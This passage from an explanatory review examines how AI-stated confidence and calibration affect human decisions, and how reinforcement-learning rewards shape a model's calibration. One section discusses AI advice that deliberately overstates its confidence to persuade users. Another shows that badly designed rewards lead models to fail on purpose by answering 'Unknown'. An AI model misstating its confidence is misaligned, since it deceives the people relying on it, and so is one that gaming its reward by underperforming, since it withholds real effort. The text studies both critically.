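| Task | Largest violation | AI alone | People alone | People who saw the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Paintings | 0.06 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
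| Sarcasm | 0.22 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Income | 0.30 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People who saw the AI's confidence beat the AI alone on just one task, cities, which was the best aligned, and by only 0.003. On income, the worst-aligned task, they almost matched the AI, but on paintings they were much further behind. The tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution because they relied on data that others collected.

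*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) later tested alignment within a single task, an online card game that 703 people played with an AI whose alignment the researchers could vary. People tended to make better decisions when alignment was better, and multicalibration improved both alignment and decisions.

Alignment may also make the best policy easier to learn. If the true frequency never falls as the AI's confidence rises, a person needs to find only one cut-off in the AI's confidence for each level of their own, instead of learning the best decision for every combination of the two. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can speed up learning. In data from two experiments with people, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that did not, as long as a weaker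 form of alignment held.

### Knowing one's own ability

Deciding when to follow an AI also requires knowing how good one's own judgment is. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 participants to judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. Two thirds of the participants saw an AI's calibrated probability for half of the photographs. They knew that the probability was calibrated and that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

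The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who saw its probabilities did worse than if they had followed the AI every time. They repeated its number, to within a point, in only 6% of their answers.

How much people gained from the AI depended on how well they knew their own ability. Before seeing the AI's probabilities, about 80% of people were overconfident, and on average people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Among people of equal ability, those whose self-knowledge was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more.

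Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time but thinks they are right 85% of the time. They judge that the person in a photograph is over 21, and the AI gives a 75% chance that the person is under 21. Half of the people in the photographs are over 21, so if the two judgments are independent, the odds that the participant is right are (0.65/0.35) / (0.75/0.25) = 0.62. That is a 38% chance, so they should switch. But if they use 85% as their accuracy, they calculate a 65% chance that they are right and keep their answer.

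If someone is right 85% of the time but believes it is 65%, the same arithmetic leads them to abandon an answer they should keep. Caplin and colleagues found this pattern. More confident people lost more when the AI was right, and less confident people lost more when it was wrong.

Less able people had the most to gain from the AI but tended to know their own ability less well. The gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 percentage points without the AI and 3.9 with it. The researchers estimate that the gap with the AI would have been 2.3 points if everyone had known their own accuracy. They didn't assign self-knowledge at random, so other traits could explain part of its effect, but adjusting for reasoning-test scores made little difference.

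Radiologists seem to differ in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis by Martin in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain.

An AI's confidence might also make people's confidence in themselves less accurate. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) points out that if this happens, people will find it harder to judge when to rely on the AI. In the medical-question experiment, a single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making those answers measurably better or worse.

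### Combining the two by formula

If people are bad at combining an AI's probability with their own judgment, a formula could do it for them. Nalisnick and colleagues examine whether the result is calibrated when both the person and the AI are.

Suppose a doctor can distinguish two equally common groups of patients, one with a 60% risk of having a disease and the other with a 90% risk. The AI can't tell the groups apart and states 75% for everyone. The doctor gives the formula only a yes or a no, and says yes for 60% of the first group and 90% of the second. Within each group, the doctor's answer is unrelated to which patients have the disease. Of patients with a yes, 78% have the disease, and of those with a no, 66% do, so the best possible formula states those two probabilities.

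These numbers match the true frequencies, so the combined forecast is calibrated in the usual sense. But it is wrong within each group the doctor could distinguish. With a decision threshold of 70%, a patient from the first group who gets a yes will receive treatment, although the doctor knew the risk was only 60%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the combined forecast stays calibrated for the AI's groups but not for the person's. In their simulations, the average error within the person's groups was 0.09 when the person and the AI had overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was independent.

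In the example, the doctor could solve the problem by giving the formula a probability instead of a yes or no. The proof assumes that people give only an answer, because they are often bad at stating their confidence.

Another formula uses a record of how often the person makes each kind of mistake, and assumes that these mistakes are independent of the AI's. The radiologists seem to have made the same assumption. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this formula on 28,997 human classifications of images that the AI had also classified, varying the AI's calibration without changing its preferred answers. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined forecast, and the combined forecast was most accurate when the AI had an ECE of 0.22. The best-calibrated AI did give the best combined forecast with simulated people who had only information that the AI lacked, such as a patient's age and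 sex.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that in most cases either the radiologist or the AI decide alone, instead of combining their judgments. A program would choose between them using the AI's probability. Nalisnick and colleagues show that such a program has to identify the cases in which the person is more likely to be right. If the radiologist relies on a clinical history that the program doesn't have, the program will make some wrong choices however well calibrated the AI is.

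## Advice that overstates its confidence

If people give an AI's probability too little weight, a developer could compensate by exaggerating it. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 40% chance and the AI states 70%, which is the true frequency even after accounting for everything this person knows. If they move halfway towards the AI's number, they end at 55%. If the AI states 100% instead, they end at the correct 70%, but someone who believes whatever the AI states ends at 100%.

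| User | Ends at, if the AI states 70% | Ends at, if the AI states 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 40%, moves halfway | 55% | 70% |
| Starts at 60%, moves halfway | 65% | 80% |
| Starts at 90%, moves halfway | 80% | 95% |
| Believes the AI | 70% | 100% |

Under the Brier score, the expected loss from miscalibration is the squared distance between a person's probability and the true frequency. Stating 100% when the true frequency is 70% reduces the loss by 0.15² = 0.0225 for someone who starts at 40% and moves halfway to the stated number, but adds 0.3² = 0.09 for someone who fully believes it. If these were the only two kinds of user, the exaggeration would lower the average loss only if more than four fifths of them moved halfway. A smaller exaggeration harms the believers less but also helps the others less. With equal numbers of both, the best number to state is 76%, which lowers the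 average loss only from 0.011 to 0.009.

### An experiment in which exaggeration helped

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested exaggerated advice on people. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or someone's income level. Each task had 32 questions. Participants marked their answer on a slider that ran from certainty in one option to certainty in the other. They then saw the advice marked on the same slider and could change their answer.

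The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice. The researchers told people that it was about 80% accurate, but not whether any particular answer was right. The advice was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

In the first round, 246 people changed their response only about half the time:

| Task | Changed their response | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy of the advice alone |
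|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 56% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 35% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 48% | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The researchers used these responses to train two small neural networks that imitate a user. One estimates the chance that a person will change their response, from features such as their initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and the person's age and education. The other predicts how large the change will be if the person makes one. On people who were not in the training data, the first network had an AUC above 0.81, and the second explained 73% of the variation in the size of the change.

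They then looked for the distortion that would most improve the imitated users' final answers. For the answer that the AI prefers, their formula is

shown log-odds = α × original log-odds + β,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and neither α nor β can be negative. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 changes nothing. With α = 1 and β = 0.54, a 70% confidence becomes 80%, 90% becomes 94% and 51% becomes 64%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends and, as long as α is above zero, it keeps the AI's answers in the same order of confidence. It therefore removes calibration but not discrimination.

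The researchers chose the α and β that gave the imitated users' final answers the best average log score. The resulting β was large, so even advice that was close to a toss-up appeared fairly confident. This fits how people had behaved. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that users changed their answers far more often when the advice was 80% to 90% confident than when it was 60% to 70% confident.

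To test the formula, the researchers recruited 50 new people for each task and showed each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration raised accuracy in nearly all the tasks, by about 2 to 6 percentage points according to Stanford HAI. With British participants, the same formula raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. With both countries combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009), and people also became more confident in their correct answers.

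### What the improvement came from

In a further experiment with 100 people, Vodrahalli and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same advice about paintings. Two of the presentations showed the same confidence for every answer.

| Confidence shown | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Exaggerated by the formula | 69.9% | 82.7% |
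| Always 75% | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Always 97.5% | 70.3% | 81.5% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the differences between the groups are uncertain. But hiding all variation in the AI's confidence did no visible harm, so people can't have been making much use of it. The exaggeration seems to have worked mainly by persuading people to follow good advice more often. Even with the formula, they stayed well below the 90% they would have reached by following the advice every time.

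Some of the exaggeration may also have corrected an understatement. If the researchers again told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, they understated its accuracy for paintings and cities, the tasks in which exaggeration helped most. An ECE of 0.074 doesn't show whether the advice was overconfident or underconfident, but averages of many people's answers tend to be underconfident.

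In theory, the best distortion depends on the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues consider someone who ignores advice unless it is at least 10 points more confident than they are, and otherwise adopts it completely. If this person is 65% confident, they will ignore a calibrated 70%, so the AI should state just over 75%. But if the advice is barely better than chance, exaggerating enough to persuade them does more harm than letting them ignore it. Overconfident users would otherwise ignore better advice, so the AI should overstate its confidence to them. It should understate its confidence to underconfident users, who would otherwise give up good answers of their own.

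### An experiment in which exaggeration hurt

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the simulated AI 70%. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and varied by up to 15 points between photographs. Each group of 42 people practised on ten photographs and then judged thirty more, answering once before and once after they saw the AI's answer.

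In the first experiment, participants received no feedback. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. People adopted the overconfident AI's answers more often, including its wrong ones, and rejected more of the underconfident AI's correct answers.

In the second experiment, with new participants, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback during the practice. About three quarters of people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their decisions did not improve significantly:

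| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy without disclosure | Gain in accuracy with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Telling people that the AI was overconfident made them less likely to adopt its wrong answers but more likely to reject its right ones. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Recalibration would have lowered only their trust in its stated confidence.

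The wording of the disclosure may have contributed, because it didn't state how overconfident the AI was. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was 10 points, so anyone who applied the example to a stated 80% would have read it as 60%, which is as far from the truth as the original number.

### Why the two experiments disagree

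Someone who always follows an AI's advice is exactly as accurate as the AI. Overstated confidence moves people towards always following it, which helps them if they would otherwise be less accurate than the AI and harms them if they would otherwise be more accurate.

In the painting experiment, people with the original advice reached 79% accuracy, while the advice alone was 90% accurate, so following it more often helped. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 12 points, from about 65% to roughly 77%, even though the AI alone was right only 70% of the time. These people were combining the AI's knowledge with their own. With the overconfident AI, people reached only about 72%.

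A rough calculation shows how much more there was to gain from persuasion in some tasks than in others. If a person's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the two would be right in different cases this often:

| Task | AI right, person wrong | Person right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 33% | 6% |
| Cities (two options) | 26% | 9% |
| Income | 23% | 15% |
| Sarcasm | 21% | 16% |
| Cities (three options, Li and colleagues) | 24% | 20% |

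With paintings, persuading people at random to switch to the AI's answer would help about five times as often as it hurt. In the three-city task it would help only 1.25 times as often as it hurt, but that should still have raised accuracy slightly. Li and colleagues estimate that adopting more of the overconfident AI's answers raised accuracy by 2.9 points, but that adopting more of its wrong answers lowered it by 6.2. This is probably because people had been using their knowledge of the cities to reject some wrong answers, and the AI's higher confidence led them to set that knowledge aside.

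The person who moves halfway in this section's opening case has nothing to add to the AI's 70%. The three-city participants evidently did, so their best final estimate was different from the AI's.

The closest recent follow-up, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), tests a different kind of distortion. In it, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with scripted AI advice given with high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but by only 2 points where it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. The researchers present this as a warning against deliberate exaggeration, but it mainly shows the value of discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. In the cases where accuracy barely rose, the AI's confidence pointed in the wrong direction,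 whereas the exaggeration formula still gives the highest confidence to the answers the AI is surest of.

### An overconfident assistant that helped forecasters

People sometimes cite *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) to argue that overconfidence is harmless. In this experiment, 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the closing value of a share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

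Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant.

The comparison with the control group shows that people forecast better with a strong model that offers numbers than with a weak one that doesn't. The strong model's general ability and its use of numbers could explain the whole improvement, so the comparison can't show that overconfidence helped. It also can't show that either assistant was better than having no AI, as Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge.

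The two stronger assistants make a fairer comparison because they used the same model, but their instructions differed in more than confidence. When the researchers asked both for direct forecasts, the overconfident assistant was less accurate on all six questions. Its forecast for migrant arrivals was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the other. Participants also forecast quantities rather than probabilities, so the results don't show whether the assistant made them overconfident.

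One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), had a large effect on the comparison. Many people seem to have given something closer to Bitcoin's price. The median forecast in the overconfident assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and happened to be nearer the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had not planned to exclude the question, so this result needs replication.

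Leaving it out also changes the result for groups. The median forecast of people with the overconfident assistant then had a larger error than the control group's (0.28 against 0.15, in units of the control group's standard deviation). An assistant can help individuals but push all their forecasts in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancel out when an organisation combines them.

### Users who learn to discount the number

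Exaggeration stops working once users recognize it. Suppose the person who starts at 40% learns that the AI's 100% really means 70%. They now move halfway to 70% and end at 55%, as they would have with an honest AI.

People can learn to allow for an AI's overconfidence quickly if they get prompt feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people predict whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, and told them the answer after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose confidence was not shifted (86%).

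The researchers describe a user's reading of the AI with a formula much like the one for exaggeration:

log-odds the user believes = b + w × log-odds the AI states.

Here b is the user's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. At the start, people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, so they treated a stated 50% as about 13%. People can undo a uniform exaggeration by changing just b and w. When the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, w had to become negative, and 44% of people failed to learn.

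These participants had ideal conditions for learning. People received no feedback in the Stanford experiment or in Li and colleagues' first experiment, and most people in the latter failed to notice the miscalibration. Exaggerated confidence is therefore most likely to last where users can't check the advice and so can't discover that it is harming them.

Users may also overreact to confident mistakes. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI's answer was right, over 60 questions with feedback. For some people, the five answers after the tenth question were confidently wrong and the rest were calibrated. From then on, they earned about 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 for people who saw only calibrated answers. Five correct answers given with low confidence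 reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents, but had less effect on trust.

The effect might be weaker with an exaggerating AI, because it would spread its confident mistakes out instead of making five in a row, but it would keep making them. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with the Stanford result, because that experiment did not examine how trust changes over time.

Exaggeration could also change how confident people are in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* notes that when people's self-confidence moves towards an AI's, overconfident people who are less confident than the AI become worse at assessing themselves. Underconfident people can become better at it. Exaggeration raises the AI's confidence above that of more people, and about 80% of participants in Caplin and colleagues' photograph study were already overconfident.

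### Should developers exaggerate?

The case for exaggeration is that a stated probability is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. If users ignore accurate advice because 70% sounds weak, showing them the calibrated number leads to mistakes they could have avoided. Zou, a researcher on the Stanford experiment, argues in Stanford HAI's article that developers should optimise AI directly for how well people perform with it.

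Vodrahalli and colleagues accept the obvious objection that the AI misleads its users, and warn that their methods are "not currently suitable for practical use". They aimed to show that developers need to take human behaviour into account. They did not test experts, tasks in which people were generally better than the AI, or users who adapt over time. They think a practical version would need an accurate model of how users respond, and would have to allow for that model's errors.

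Even a good model of the average user would leave some people worse off. A developer could adjust the stated probability for each person, but then two people asking the same question would see different probabilities and could not compare them. Someone who wanted the true chance, perhaps to combine it with other evidence, could not get it.

Developers also have a reason to make an AI exaggerate its confidence when this doesn't help users. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). A company that tuned its AI's confidence to please users could therefore raise the AI's ratings while making users' decisions worse. Li and colleagues worry that people with a stake in a decision could use the same method to steer users into harmful choices, and call for an industry standard on whether to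 allow such tuning.

Developers have more honest ways to get people to take good advice seriously. For paintings, they could state that the AI is right 90% of the time and that people working alone are right 64% of the time. It is unclear whether this would work as well as exaggeration, since Li and colleagues found that disclosing accurate information about an AI can also backfire. Where people have nothing to add, the AI could make the decision itself, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest for many X-rays.

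Unlike people, software doesn't tend to underweight a forecast, so exaggerating the forecast can only mislead it. For example, a program that follows Kelly's rule will stake too much if the forecast is exaggerated, and can go broke on bets that were worth making. Stanford HAI's article therefore limits the case for exaggeration to AI that advises people, and recommends calibrated probabilities for systems that act largely on their own.

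A developer could store the calibrated probability for software and exaggerate only the one shown to people. This works as long as software never uses the exaggerated figure. But a user can copy a chatbot's "80%" into a spreadsheet, and an AI agent can read it in a report that another model wrote for people. In both cases, the software would use 80% with no indication that the calibrated probability was 70%.

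## What training for calibration should aim at

The exaggeration formula adjusts a probability after a model has produced it. Developers can also shape the probabilities earlier, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever probability the model states, so this reward doesn't train the model to state truthful probabilities.

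In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. After training with the standard reward, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. That equals its share of wrong answers, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time.

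### Rewarding answers and confidence together

Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for being right. A model that states a probability c earns

- 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer;
- −c² for a wrong answer.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(p − c)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − c)².

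For any given answer, the model does best by stating c = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The same reward therefore encourages the model both to state its confidence honestly and to try to answer correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six unfamiliar tasks | AUC on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
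| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without one.

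The separate confidence model did nearly as well on familiar questions, so a developer who can run two models doesn't need the new reward there. After training on mathematics, the separate model was better than plain RLCR at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's advantage was clearest on unfamiliar tasks, but its ECE there was still large, at 0.21. On those tasks, the RLCR model also gave contradictory answers to the same question, with probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

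Wu, Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used proper scoring rules to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. A small model can evidently learn to judge its own knowledge about as well as a much larger one. But matching the larger models is a weak test, because models of that period were often badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

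An outside comparison is less favourable to RLCR. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics. RLCR's accuracy was 0.6 and 2.0 percentage points below that of ordinary training for two of them, but 7.4 points below for the third, a Llama model (52.1% against 59.5%). RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar tasks was between 0.20 and 0.28. Lee and Lee were testing their own method, which also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. That method recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy and reduced its ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.28 to 0.19. The proof that RLCR rewards accuracy applies to the best possible model, and real training may stop well short of it.

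### Rewards that make failure pay

A developer who wants better calibration might simply increase the Brier penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show why this can go wrong. With the penalty doubled, a right answer earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c². A model that tries its best and states c = p can expect

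p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p.

This is negative whenever p is below 50%. But the model can always score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", and stating 0% confidence.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, RLCR | Honest attempt, doubled penalty | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
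| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the best probability to state for an answer that is certain to be wrong is 0%. With the doubled penalty, such an answer also earns more reward on average than one with a 40% chance of being right. Under that penalty, when the chance is below 25%, improving it slightly lowers the model's average reward.

Tan and colleagues trained several small models with different rewards. In their version of HotpotQA, easy questions came with both of the relevant paragraphs, medium ones with one and hard ones with neither. The open model Qwen 2.5 3B had this accuracy after training:

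| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost more than half of its right answers on hard questions and about a sixth on easy ones, as we would expect if it gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. The log score reduced accuracy more because it rewards failing on purpose more than trying when the chance of success is below 65%. When the researchers rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions, because a reliably wrong answer can earn the same calibration score as a reliably right one and is much easier to produce.

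A bad incentive doesn't always take effect, however. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy on hard problems only from 32.3% to 31.9% on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, but on another set, DeepMath, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers. Tan and colleagues don't know why the results differed. A developer who tests a reward on one set of problems therefore can't assume it is safe on others. Average accuracy can also hide the damage if the model improves on easy questions but stops solving hard ones.

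A model does no harm by withholding an answer that the user would have ignored. A user who acts only on answers that are at least 50% likely to be right loses nothing when the model withholds one that is 30% likely to be right. But a researcher looking for ideas to test might consider any answer that is at least 10% likely to be right, so withholding the same answer would deprive them of a useful lead.

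### Building a reward from decisions

The abstention rule provides a way to design rewards without this flaw. For a user with threshold t, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −t/(1 − t) and no answer 0. If a model states c, every user with a threshold below c relies on the answer and everyone else ignores it. A developer can give each threshold a weight w(t) and add up the results:

- reward for a right answer = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt;
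- reward for a wrong answer = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

With the weight 2(1 − t), these become

- ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²;
- −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

The RLCR reward, which combines a bonus with a Brier penalty, exactly equals the total benefit to a population of users who decide for themselves whether to rely on the model.

This also explains why the model can't raise its reward by giving a worse answer. If the model states its true chance p, a user with a threshold t below p gains (p − t)/(1 − t) on average. This gain is positive and grows with p, so a better answer raises the total whatever the weights are. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every smooth reward that never discourages honesty or effort has this form, apart from fixed bonuses for right and wrong answers. The bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the one for a wrong answer. The doubled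 Brier penalty breaks this condition because, at a stated probability of 0%, it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

RLCR's weight of 2(1 − t) is larger for users with low thresholds, but those users have less at stake. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 at a threshold of 10% and 9 at a threshold of 90%. If we rescale each user's gains and losses so that the losses from the two mistakes are t and 1 − t, as in earlier sections, we have to divide the weight by 1 − t. The weight is then 2 at every threshold, which agrees with the earlier result that the Brier score treats all thresholds equally.

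### Rewards that lean one way

RLCR penalizes overstating a probability by 20 points as much as understating it by 20 points. Other weights penalize one error more than the other. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) gives every threshold the same weight on the original scale, where high thresholds involve larger stakes. An answer with stated probability c then scores c if it is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, which falls without limit as c approaches 100%.

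If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected BAS reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Overstatement lowers it more because it crosses thresholds above 70%, which have more weight than the thresholds below 70% that understatement crosses.

Stating 70% is still best, so a model that could state exactly the right number would gain nothing by aiming higher or lower. But models give different numbers when they answer the same question several times. Suppose a model's stated number is always 20 points above or below some central value, with equal chances. Under RLCR, the best central value for this answer is still 70%. Under the BAS reward it is 60%, because a central value of 70% would sometimes produce a 90%, which BAS penalizes heavily. The lower central value is a safety margin against this variation.

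Tan and colleagues compared rewards along this range. In the table, the weights are on the scale where the harms from the two mistakes add up to 1, and k controls the strength of the lean.

| Reward | Weight on threshold t | Cheaper error |
|---|---|---|
| "Overconfidence-k" | proportional to 1/(t + 1/k) | Overstating |
| RLCR | the same everywhere | Neither |
| "Underconfidence-k" | proportional to 1/(1 − t + 1/k) | Understating |
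| BAS | 1/(1 − t) | Understating |

The models' errors followed the predicted order, except for one model that often failed to produce answers in the required format. Models trained with the standard reward, which puts no weight on any threshold, were the most overconfident. Those trained with an overconfidence reward with k = 1,000 were slightly less so, and overconfidence kept falling as the rewards penalized understatement less. On BigMath, both RLCR and the BAS reward left Qwen 2.5 3B well calibrated, so a reward that penalizes understatement less doesn't necessarily make a model underconfident. It may only offset the model's initial overconfidence.

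The BAS reward lowered accuracy on DeepMath, which the theory doesn't predict. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 33% of the easy problems with this reward and 53% with the standard one, and its accuracy on medium and hard problems was also more than 10 percentage points lower. The reward gave the model no incentive to fail, so it probably made learning harder. On the other three sets of questions, accuracy with the two rewards differed by at most about 3 points.

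### Five scoring rules for one forecaster

When a model forecasts an election or an inflation figure, it can't bring about the outcome that suits its forecast. It therefore can't fail on purpose to improve its score, and a developer can train it on a proper scoring rule alone. In theory any proper scoring rule will do, because a truthful forecast gets the best expected score under all of them.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters in practice. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The model read summaries of articles from before the forecast date, and the researchers scored its forecasts against what happened. They trained it separately with each of five scoring rules, keeping the data, the number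 of steps and the other settings the same.

Three of the rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two, from the beta family, put most of their weight on a limited range of decision thresholds. Beta(2,8) has its greatest weight at 12.5% and almost none above 50%. Beta(8,8) has 90% of its weight between 30% and 70%. The researchers then tested the models on 965 new questions, with five forecasts for each:

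| Trained on | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rules improved the forecasts. For comparison, a forecaster who always stated the overall frequency of "yes", 28.5%, would have a Brier score of 0.204. The first four models have similar accuracy, but their calibration errors differ more, and the one trained on Beta(8,8) is clearly worse calibrated than the others.

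Similar Brier scores can also conceal different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement over the untrained model into three parts. *Bias* is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. *Information* is variation in the forecasts that follows the outcomes, and *noise* is variation that has nothing to do with them. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative number means that the model got worse in that respect:

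| Trained on | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Most of the improvement came from removing bias, which recalibration could also do. The rules differ mainly in the other two columns, information and noise. Turtel and colleagues suggest that extra information is most valuable to someone who uses forecasts to set priorities, and low noise to someone who acts on a single forecast. By this reasoning, a team that ranks risks would choose the model trained on the Brier score, and a person who asks one question and acts on the reply would choose the one trained on the log score. Someone who can ask several times can combine the replies to reduce noise. Taking the median of five forecasts raised the Brier-trained model's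 AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log-trained model's from 0.741 to 0.752.

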